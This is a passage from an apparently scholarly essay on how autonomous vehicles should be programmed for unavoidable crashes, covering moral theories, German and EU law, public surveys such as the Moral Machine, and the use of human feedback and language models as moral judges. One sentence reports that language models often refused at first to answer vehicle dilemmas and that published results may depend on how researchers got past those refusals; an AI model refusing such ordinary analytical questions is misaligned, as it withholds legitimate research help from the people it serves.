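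A second family of theories forbids redirecting harm onto someone who was safe, but this prohibition may not cover an AV. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, returns to Philippa Foot's original case, in which the tram driver decides. Foot held that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. The driver will kill someone on either track, so both options breach the duty not to harm, and he may steer towards the one person. The bystander at the switch, whom Judith Jarvis Thomson added later, would only fail to help the five by doing nothing. An AV resembles the driver because it will hit the three people if it doesn't swerve, so on Foot's view it may swerve. Forbidding the swerve requires a further principle, such as the one Lawlor draws from how responsibilities are distributed on the road.

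Programmers who adopt the ban face two difficulties. The first is that "redirecting" must be defined against a baseline path, and staying in lane is only one of the paths a planner compares. The baseline could also be the path the car chose a moment ago or a straight line with the brakes on, and on a bend all three differ.

The other difficulty is that every swerve has some chance of hurting somebody, so an absolute ban would stop a car from steering round a child even if the chance of a person being behind a hedge were one in a million. A threshold avoids this, but injuries can still add up across a fleet. If the ban applied only above a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury, a fleet that made 100,000 swerves a year, each just under the threshold, would injure about 100 bystanders a year without breaking the rule.

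The collection *Autonomes Fahren – Technische, rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Aspekte* raises a related choice about traffic law. Engineers can write a law as a constraint, which rules out any path that breaks it, or as a cost, which only makes such a path less attractive. They face the same choice with moral duties. The car will follow a duty written as a constraint even when the result is absurd, but it will breach one written as a cost whenever the benefit is large enough.

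The doctrine of double effect is more permissive than a ban on redirecting. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) lists its four conditions: the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent foresees the harm but does not intend it, the harm is not the means to the good, and there is a proportionate reason. Swerving in the fixed case plausibly meets all four. Software has no intentions to inspect, but engineers can test the third condition by deleting the victim from a simulation. The swerve passes because it would still save the three people without the bystander. The manoeuvre in Keeling's motorcyclist case fails the test because it achieves nothing unless the car hits the motorcyclist. The fourth condition is harder to test, since the doctrine does not specify how many injuries make a reason proportionate.

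*According to Whose Morals?* concludes that moral preferences cannot be translated into a formal specification at all. That seems too strong, because a team could write either harm minimisation or a ban on swerving in a few lines. But the team would have to add numbers and definitions that the theory did not supply.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, the right principle is one that nobody could reasonably reject, and people's complaints are compared one at a time instead of added up. In the fixed case, the bystander's complaint against swerving is exactly as strong as the complaint each of the other three people has against staying. Scanlon allowed numbers to break such ties, which favours the swerve, but critics doubt that this is consistent with refusing to add up complaints.

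The answer is clearer if people choose the principle before they know which of the four they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them faces a 75 percent chance of injury if the AV stays and 25 percent if it swerves, so they would choose the swerve. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes equal chances. Some people hardly ever travel by car, and they would be agreeing to a risk for other people's benefit.

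### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which produced 20 rules. Its 14 members, chaired by a former constitutional court judge, included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the automobile club and the consumer federation. That breadth gives the rules more standing than any one philosopher's theory, although none of the members came from a pedestrian or cycling organisation.

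The Commission strictly prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also put human life above animals and property. The Commission saw a flaw in this second rule, since damage to property can mean an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It kept the rule because the rule was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. Those are respectable reasons, but a validator should note that they are partly about engineering, and that the rule may be wrong when a car could hit a tanker.

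In Rule 9, the Commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" and that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. The last clause probably protects the bystander in the fixed case, though the rules do not define who counts as uninvolved. If the single victim were in another car, that protection would not apply, and a programmer could not tell from the rules whether the ban on offsetting or the permission to reduce injuries takes priority.

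Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006, in a case about an aviation security law, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The Commission thought that programming a car in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, minimising the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

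That condition is very demanding. Suppose everyone in a city of one million walks, half also travel by car, and AVs encounter the fixed case 100 times a year.

| | Always stay | Always swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 300 | 100 |
| Yearly risk for someone who walks and travels by car | 600 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Yearly risk for someone who only walks | 0 | 100 in a million |

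Swerving prevents two-thirds of the injuries but fails the condition because it leaves people who only walk worse off. It would fail even a looser test that only forbids raising anyone's risk.

The Commission then refused to infer from the vaccination argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It said the answer might differ when several people are already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree and called for further study. Kirchmair finds the Commission's explanation confused. A more charitable reading is that the Commission was distinguishing policies made in advance from decisions about identifiable people. That distinction is little help to a programmer, because software makes decisions about identifiable people by following a policy made in advance.

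Rule 8 states that real dilemmas depend on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise the response to them or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. It warns against using the law's leniency towards a driver who acts in an emergency as a template for software. This warning is sound, because a court that excuses one frightened person has not approved a policy. But a car that has no rule for dilemmas will still act when it encounters one, and its ordinary cost function will determine what it does.

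### What German law requires

A law has advantages over a commission's report because an elected legislature passes it and it binds every manufacturer equally. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's 2021 act as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving. The act requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When harm to one interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. When danger to one life or another is unavoidable, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

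The German federal government argued in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), that any list of individual dilemmas would have gaps, so the law should set only an abstract framework for programming.

That framework leaves the meaning of "personal characteristics" unclear. The bill gives age, gender and constitution as examples, but Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether breaking a traffic rule also counts. If it does, a car could not favour a law-abiding pedestrian over a jaywalker.

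The ban on personal characteristics also appears to forbid using age to estimate harm. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a system that predicted severity as accurately as possible would use age, and a car minimising harm would then steer towards the younger person. If the ban does rule this out, engineers have to use a deliberately cruder estimate, and the act does not specify how crude.

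A manufacturer also cannot determine from the act's text whether a car may sacrifice some people to save a greater number. Kirchmair points out that the act contains neither the Commission's general ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to protect as many people as possible. Kriebitz and colleagues still think it plausible that the act follows the Commission and the constitutional court in rejecting such trade-offs, but they ask for a clear statement. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity strictly forbids these trade-offs. Kirchmair argues that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such prohibition, and that its duty to protect life may even support saving the greater number.

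Some of the detail is in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), which the legislature last amended in May 2026. It requires an AV to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. In the fixed case the swerve endangers the bystander, so this clause does not require it, but the clause does not expressly forbid it either.

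The ordinance is firmer about passengers. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the ordinance, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's must now not give those people's protection lower priority. This rules out systematically favouring passengers, but it does not determine what a car should do when it can save only one passenger or one pedestrian.

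Another clause affects the same balance much less visibly. The ordinance takes its emergency braking tests from a UN regulation that requires at least 5 m/s², but manufacturers must depart from that figure where the vehicle's characteristics call for it. The ordinance gives the example of a vehicle with standing passengers, who may need gentler braking. At 30 km/h, a shuttle braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 7 metres. At 3 m/s², an invented figure, it would hit a pedestrian 7 metres ahead at about 19 km/h. Gentler braking may be right, because standing passengers can be badly hurt in a hard stop, but it shifts danger from passengers to pedestrians, and the manufacturer proposes and justifies the number. An auditor who read only the clause on passengers and other people's lives would miss this shift.

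The ordinance also covers the kind of decision that went wrong in the Cruise crash. An AV without conventional controls may leave a minimal risk condition only when its technical supervisor, a human who can approve manoeuvres remotely, initiates the move. This rule might not have kept the Cruise car in place, because the software had not classified its first stop as final.

These provisions have so far had little testing on German roads. The German parliament's research service reported in late May 2026 that vehicles of this kind may operate only in individually approved areas and were not yet in use in significant numbers (*Autonomes Fahren*, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

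### European recommendations and rules

In September 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an independent expert group. According to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), the report makes 20 recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility for manufacturers, policymakers and others.

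The group largely stopped asking whom a car should hit. It recommended reducing the inequalities in vulnerability between road users, and handling dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. These principles fit real planning software better than the German rules do because they apply throughout a journey, and engineers have since built a planning algorithm on them. They can be used to assess whether the car's general way of driving spreads risk fairly, but they don't determine what it should do in the fixed case.

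The recommendations do not settle how to measure fairness. If a cyclist at 15 km/h and a driver at 45 km/h face the same risk per kilometre, the driver faces three times the cyclist's risk per hour. A developer could therefore justify different passing distances by choosing a different unit.

The recommendations are advice, but the EU also has binding rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems, and its current version dates from March 2026. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* reports that the regulation prohibits discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, much as the German act does. As of May 2026, EU approval was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for transparency and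 human oversight, but *According to Whose Morals?* notes that it prescribes no substantive moral rules.

### One setting for everyone or a choice for each user

Where the law sets no rule, somebody else decides. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) that the passenger should decide, using a control that runs from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours those in the car. The manufacturer would carry out the choice. The main attraction is that passengers, rather than a company, would decide whether to risk their own lives for a stranger. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had a similar worry about a car that drives its owner off a cliff to spare children on the road. Even if the programmer's decision were ethically correct, somebody other than the owner would have decided on the owner's death.

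Gogoll and Müller argued for the opposite arrangement in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They expect personal settings to produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The invented figures below illustrate this with one person's yearly risk of death, in millionths.

| This person's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects themselves |
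|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 2 | 5 |
| Protect the occupants | 1 | 4 |

Whatever other people choose, this person is safer with the selfish setting. But if everyone chooses it, each person faces a risk of 4. A mandatory setting would reduce that risk to 2. Gogoll and Müller argue that people should accept the mandatory setting because it is in each person's interest, even though the car might sacrifice them.

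The argument is persuasive for people who all use cars and face similar risks. It is weaker for people who only walk, because they have no setting to choose and may not benefit from a mandatory one. A mandatory setting also puts the same mistake into every car if the rule is wrong. But neither objection makes the knob a better option, because a pedestrian has even less say over a stranger's egoistic setting than over a public rule, and it's unclear who should choose the setting in a robotaxi with four passengers. In Germany, the ordinance now rules out the egoistic end of the knob's range.

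Kirchmair says manufacturers should not decide moral rules. Kriebitz and colleagues agree, arguing that companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so when ethics gives no clear answer. That seems right for whether the number of people at risk should matter, but it can't be right for every moral decision rule, since no legislature could set each threshold in a planner. A workable division would have public bodies set the priorities and require companies to disclose the numbers they use to implement them.

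### Deciding under moral uncertainty

A public body may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends treating this somewhat like uncertainty about facts, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (Bhargava and Kim, 2017) applies the idea to cars. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. It works like Keeling's formula for uncertain outcomes, with moral theories in place of states of the world. The decision-maker picks the option A with the largest sum Σ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A), where C(Tᵢ) is the credence, or degree of belief, in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the option's choiceworthiness, or how strongly that theory favours it.

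In the fixed case, suppose the decision-maker has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that minimises injuries and 0.4 in a theory that bans redirecting harm. Under the first theory, staying scores −3 and swerving scores −1. Under the second, staying scores 0 and swerving scores −B, where B is the badness of breaking the ban, measured in injuries.

- Staying: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 0 = −1.8
- Swerving: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−B) = −0.6 − 0.4B

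Swerving is the better choice only if 0.4B is less than 1.2, that is, if B is less than 3. Neither theory gives a value for B. Under harm minimisation, the breach is not a wrong, and the ban does not measure wrongs in injuries. If someone treats the ban as absolute, B is infinite, and the car would have to stay in its lane even if the credence in the ban were only 1 percent and swerving would save a thousand people.

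Following whichever theory seems most likely would remove the need for B, but it ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how the decision-maker counts theories. If minimising harm has a probability of 0.6, the car swerves. If that 0.6 is split evenly between minimising the number of injuries and minimising their total severity, the ban becomes the most likely single theory and the car does not swerve.

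Another reply, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour for some cases, is to rescale the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance. With only two options, the gap between them is then the same size under both theories, so the more likely theory wins and the car swerves. Adding a third option can reverse the result, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the car could also fail to brake, which would be as bad as ten injuries but redirects nothing. The scores for staying, swerving and failing to brake are now −3, −1 and −10 under harm minimisation, and 0, −B and 0 under the ban. After rescaling, the gap between staying and swerving is about 0.52 for harm minimisation and 2.12 for the ban. Multiplying by the credences gives 0.31 in favour of swerving and 0.85 in favour of staying, so the car stays. Defenders can rescale over a much wider set of options to prevent this, but then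 someone has to choose the set.

A more modest use of the method is to leave B unknown and calculate how large it would have to be to change the answer.

| Credence in minimising injuries | Swerving wins if B is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 injuries |
| 0.6 | 3 injuries |
| 0.8 | 8 injuries |
| 0.9 | 18 injuries |

If people who accept the ban would all put B above 20, the car should stay at any of these credences, and the committee need not settle whether it is 60 or 80 percent confident. If they would put B anywhere between 1 and 10, the method has not settled the matter, and a published decision by a legitimate body is better than a formula that relies on a guessed number. The credences raise a similar question, since an engineer has no special right to impose private doubts on everyone else who uses the streets.

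A team can sometimes avoid needing B. If driving 5 km/h slower on that street would have let the AV stop behind the stalled car, both theories favour the lower speed, and the team still has to decide how much delay the added safety is worth.

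## Taking the rule from what people or language models prefer

When no theory or statute settles a moral decision rule, a team may ask people what they prefer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that centuries of philosophical debate about ethical principles have not produced a specification engineers could use, and that society's combined opinion is a workable substitute. They also cite the idea that a group's combined judgment can be better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out. Another argument is democratic, that everyone who uses the streets bears some risk from these cars and so has a claim to be asked.

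### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, each with between 182 and 451 participants. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one.

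The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying such a car, or about making the rule compulsory.

| Question, answered on a scale up to 100 | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to protect the passenger at all costs (0) or to minimise casualties (100)? | 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to minimise casualties? | 19 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers at all costs? | 50 |
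| Should the law require cars to sacrifice their passenger to save ten people? | about 40 |
| How likely are you to buy an AV if the government imposes such a rule? | 21 |
| How likely are you to buy one if it does not? | 59 |

A manufacturer that based its rule on the first row would build a different car from one that used the next two rows. The respondents wanted other people's cars to be unselfish, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller described, but disliked the mandatory setting that the two proposed as a solution.

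Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory rule could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off AVs. Suppose, for illustration, that AVs would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that a self-sacrificing rule would prevent five more. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for those 1,000 deaths. This is a serious argument against the rule, but it depends on people doing what they said in a 2015 survey, when almost none of them had seen an AV. The researchers caution that opinion might change. Willingness to buy an AV also matters less for robotaxis, because passengers only choose a ride and may never learn what rule the car follows in a crash.

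### The Moral Machine and its forced choices

Edmond Awad and colleagues put similar dilemmas to far more people through a website, the Moral Machine, and published the results in 2018. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes was about to kill one of two groups, and the user chose which group would die. The groups combined 20 types of character, including pregnant women, doctors, athletes and dogs.

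The researchers then estimated how much each factor, such as age, changed a group's chance of being spared when everything else stayed the same. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences they found, from strongest to weakest:

1. humans over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. people obeying the law over people breaking it
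5. high social status over low
6. people of healthy weight over overweight people
7. females over males
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

The strength of these preferences varied between three groups of countries: Western, Eastern (covering much of Asia) and Southern (centred on Central and South America). Western participants, for example, were much more inclined to save the larger number of people. A company that followed the data would therefore have to give the number of lives more weight in Toronto than in Tokyo. It could not follow several of the preferences in Germany, where the law forbids cars to weigh lives by age or gender.

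Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the design of the survey. Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of people want a car to ignore gender, 15 percent want it to spare women and 5 percent want it to spare men. If the survey offers only "spare the woman" and "spare the man", the 80 percent have to pick one, and if they pick at random, 55 percent of all answers will spare the woman. An analyst would report a preference for women, although most people wanted the car to ignore gender. With millions of answers, the result would also be highly statistically significant.

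When researchers offer a third option, treating people equally, many participants choose it, but how many depends on the wording. Bigman and Gray's first study described the option in favourable terms. When their second study used less favourable terms, the option's share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. These results show that the original survey missed a widely held view, but they don't reliably measure how many people hold it.

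Paulo and Bigman point out that "equally" is also ambiguous, and they propose impartiality as a better concept. A participant who ticks the box has not chosen between the word's possible meanings. In the case of the three people in a stalled car and the bystander on the pavement, a programmer could take equal treatment to mean giving each group the same chance, which would require a coin toss, counting each person as one, which favours swerving, or ignoring everything about the victims, including how many there are.

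Survey results can also change with the kind of options offered. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best outcome. In another survey it describes, participants found it more acceptable to save the larger number of people. Someone who consulted only one of these surveys could easily misjudge what the public wants.

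### Asking the same person twice

A preference is a poor guide to design if the person who expressed it would say something else the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's moral preferences stay the same over time. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 of these choices per session for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly with the layout changed. In the larger of the two studies, the researchers analysed 52 people who had given at least half of the answers requested.

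When one patient obviously had the stronger claim, participants chose the same one more than 99 percent of the time. In the three controversial pairs, they chose the patient they usually favoured 86 to 88 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair. Someone who chooses their usual patient 86 percent of the time would answer the same question differently in two separate surveys about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

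Carelessness is unlikely to explain why people changed their answers, because they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that they rated the two patients almost equally. Surveys are therefore least reliable for close calls, where a design team most needs help.

How far this applies to driving is uncertain, because the participants were judging patients. The larger study also excluded 30 of its 82 recruits for giving too few answers. However, Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of trolley-style dilemmas in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their view. Their own study measured individuals, not the public as a whole. If people change their minds at random, the average of a large sample could stay steady.

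People sometimes change their minds for the better. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependants should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which takes its title from this problem, gave 1,410 people repeated kidney-allocation choices over five sessions. A designer who averages a person's earlier and later answers treats a correction as an error. Asking for reasons takes longer, but it helps to distinguish corrections from errors.

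### Turning millions of answers into one rule

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to build a system that could choose for a car. LaCroix notes that Awad had described the survey's purpose as purely descriptive, although he was also one of the system's authors. It works in four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people.
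2. Estimate a list of weights for each voter, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed. A voter with weights β gives outcome x the score β · x, and the probability of choosing x over z is Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1.
3. Average all the voters' weights.
4. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest. The system would do this only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma, and every legal rule, had failed to settle it.

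The second step must fit a model with 23 features to about 14 answers from each voter. In the researchers' simulations with ten features, 30 answers per voter gave the right winner in 84 percent of cases, and 100 answers did so in 92 percent. With 20 features, 30 answers gave the right winner in 75 percent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble each other. That assumption helps predict the typical voter, but it could make unusual voters look more typical than they are.

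Averaging also gives more influence to voters whose answers fit a consistent pattern, because the formula gives them larger weights. Suppose that one decided voter has a weight of 2 in favour of pedestrians over passengers and two hesitant voters each have a weight of 0.5 the other way. The average is (2 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.33 in favour of pedestrians, although two of the three voters lean towards passengers. The weights may not measure strength of feeling, which some people would want to count, because a large weight in this system may only mean that someone applied a simple rule 14 times.

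The finished system made the same choice as the full set of modelled voters in 98.2 percent of two-way dilemmas. This figure could easily mislead someone who saw it in a safety case, because the test verified only that averaging the voters' models gives nearly the same results as consulting every one. The researchers could not check the models against what the 1.3 million people would have chosen, and they did not intend the test to show that the choices were right. They also accept that the set of features is open to challenge, because it includes gender and profession and leaves out probabilities and degrees of injury.

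Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to minorities. They imagine two groups, each with identical views inside it, and draw each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree on everything, and at 180 degrees on nothing. Averaging produces a third arrow in between, closer to the majority's. Their formulas give these results for a minority of 30 percent:

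| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disagreements the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 17% | 30% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 26% |
| 150 degrees | 83% | 13% |

The minority gets roughly its share when the groups nearly agree, and much less when they are far apart. This is still better than a separate majority vote on each case, in which the minority would win nothing.

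The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. A majority that knows the minority's answers can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction until the average equals what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disagreement. Moral Machine users had little reason to do this on a website, but they would have more if they knew their answers would control real cars.

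Other ways of combining answers also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every disagreement, even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights gives a 30 percent minority its way 30 percent of the time, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. It would also be hard to defend to the family of someone killed because of a randomly chosen stranger's opinion.

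A proportional share may not be the right goal. If the minority consists of wheelchair users and the disagreement is about how long a car should wait for them to cross, they need to win that disagreement. Winning 30 percent of all disagreements would help them little if they lost every one that affected their safety.

### Training a car on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a newer method that avoids writing out the weights. People compare pairs of behaviours, software fits a reward model that predicts which ones they prefer, and a second program, the policy, learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to unavoidable collisions. Its policy takes over when braking can't prevent a crash, and chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

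The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and labelled each with the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. They trained a policy on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. When trained with human feedback, the policy matched the label in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5 percent). When they instead trained it directly on a reward they had designed, it peaked at 90.3 percent. They conclude that the human raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the policy learned this preference from them.

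The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The feedback came from two people, both recruited from a college population. Given sampling error alone, 17 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 58 percent. That result isn't directly comparable with the 90.3 percent, which is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3 percent can't be a score on the 40 test cases, because 36 correct answers would be 90 percent and 37 would be 92.5 percent.

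The pattern of errors also suggests a technical fault. The policy trained on feedback often swerved right but never left. Raters who disliked swerving should have discouraged both. Swerving left was the labelled answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a policy that always did so would have matched 50 percent of the labels. The researchers report that the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the data instead of the raters' general preferences.

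The talk of self-sacrifice is also puzzling. The labels count only injured pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should normally make choices that match the labels.

The labelled answers are the ones that one theory requires, so the 42.5 percent score measures agreement with that theory. Someone who thinks a car should not swerve into a bystander would want the car to score lower. So even if the raters did reject the labelled answers, that would not show that feedback made the car less ethical.

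Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and don't claim that their findings apply to people in general. But the experiment shows that a team can set out to build a car that minimises casualties, add human feedback and end up with a car that does something else. The team discovered this because it had written down the intended answer for every scenario. A company that relied on feedback alone would have had nothing to compare the policy with.

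### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow, so a developer may be tempted to ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to label thousands of driving scenarios overnight. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of such models on 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. He calculated how strongly each of the nine factors influenced a model's choices and measured how far that profile was from the human average.

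Larger models were closer to the human profile. A tenfold increase in size reduced their distance from it by about 21 percent, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models. Size explained only about half the variation. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 52 models with a similar result.

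Takemoto describes this as better alignment and more reliable moral judgment, but the measure doesn't show that the judgment is more reliable. The human profile includes preferences for people of high status and people who are not overweight, so a model that ignored status and weight, as most people would want, would score worse. The profile also comes from the forced choices that Bigman and Gray criticised. A high score therefore shows that a model answers like a Moral Machine user, including in ways that many of those users might have rejected if the website had let them.

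A simple way to test a model's judgment without assuming a right answer is to ask the same question in two forms. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deer that a driver has hit and badly injured. In one version, a friend who can end its suffering is waiting for the driver's decision, and the model decides whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model decides whether the driver should stop the friend. Someone with a view about the deer will answer yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no to both would have the driver do nothing, whatever happens to the deer, which psychologists call omission bias.

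Across 218 such pairs, eight models answered no to both questions in 6 to 55 percent of cases. In the three model families that allowed a comparison by size, the larger model showed less of the bias. Among five further models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no to both in 18 percent of cases and Grok 4.3 in 12 percent. Grok also answered yes to both in 15 percent of cases, which Claude almost never did, so Grok contradicted itself more often overall.

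The instructions given to the models made a large difference.

| Instruction | Average share of pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, then answer again | 40% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, then answer again | 57% |

The last two instructions made the bias worse, although they sound like good ways to reduce it. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to inaction early then finds reasons to defend it. Thinking step by step helped, but some of the improvement came from models answering yes to both questions instead, a pattern that rose from 6 to 14 percent.

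These figures overstate how often the problem would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose the 218 pairs because simulated philosophers disagreed about them. The average rate was 30 percent for those pairs, but 17 percent in random samples from the full collection. The cases are general dilemmas, few of them about driving, and stronger models have since replaced those tested. The paper also summarises a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people but used only 13 pairs of cases.

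Omission bias would matter a great deal in driving because, as with the ban on redirecting harm, it is often unclear which path counts as doing nothing. A model labelling scenarios could favour whichever path the prompt happened to describe as staying on course, and a car trained on those labels would learn that preference.

Other features of a prompt may also affect a model's answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) cites research that found cultural and linguistic biases in models' moral answers, but notes that translation may have introduced errors into such comparisons. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused at first to answer dilemmas about AVs, so published results may depend partly on how researchers got past the refusals.

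A team that still wants to use a language model could give it every scenario in both forms, in several wordings and in more than one language, and discard the labels whenever the answers conflict. People could then examine those scenarios themselves. Consistent answers could still be wrong, since a model can show the same bias every time.

### From "people prefer it" to "it is right"

If a survey avoided all these faults and found that 80 percent of people wanted cars to spare executives before homeless people, few would conclude that cars ought to do so. An argument from what people prefer to what is right needs a further premise.

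According to relativism, a society's moral beliefs determine what is right for that society. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if most people in one culture believe a manoeuvre is right and most people in another believe it is wrong, a relativist must say that it is right in the first culture and wrong in the second. A universalist must say that at least one of the cultures is mistaken. Relativists can accept a car that changes its rules at a border, as cars already do with speed limits. They have more trouble saying whose beliefs count when a country, a city and its cyclists all disagree. They also have no reason to use a worldwide average, which may not match the beliefs of any society.

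A more modest premise is that public opinion is evidence of what is right, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works only if people are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each person has a 51 percent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 people is right about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of a million is right almost always. If each person's chance is 49 percent, the majority of a million is almost always wrong. The Moral Machine's size therefore doesn't protect against a bias that its users shared or that the questions introduced.

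Defenders of surveys can reply that they never claimed to discover moral truth. When reasonable people disagree, somebody still has to choose a rule, and there is more reason to obey one that reflects what the public wants than one chosen by a company's engineers. This is the best argument for asking the public, and it also responds to Himmelreich's call for a fair procedure.

But most of these surveys don't meet the requirements for legitimacy. Moral Machine users were whoever chose to visit the website, and nobody told them they were voting. The people at greatest risk from a rule had no special chance to object to it. Bonnefon and colleagues also found that their respondents called the self-sacrificing rule moral but opposed a law to enforce it, so approving of a rule in a survey is not the same as agreeing to live under it.

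A better process is possible on a smaller scale. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version of their system built for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, all of whom knew the work and had a stake in the outcome. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. A city could set up a similar panel that included pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people, and let them discuss the cases before they voted. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some researchers, that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment.

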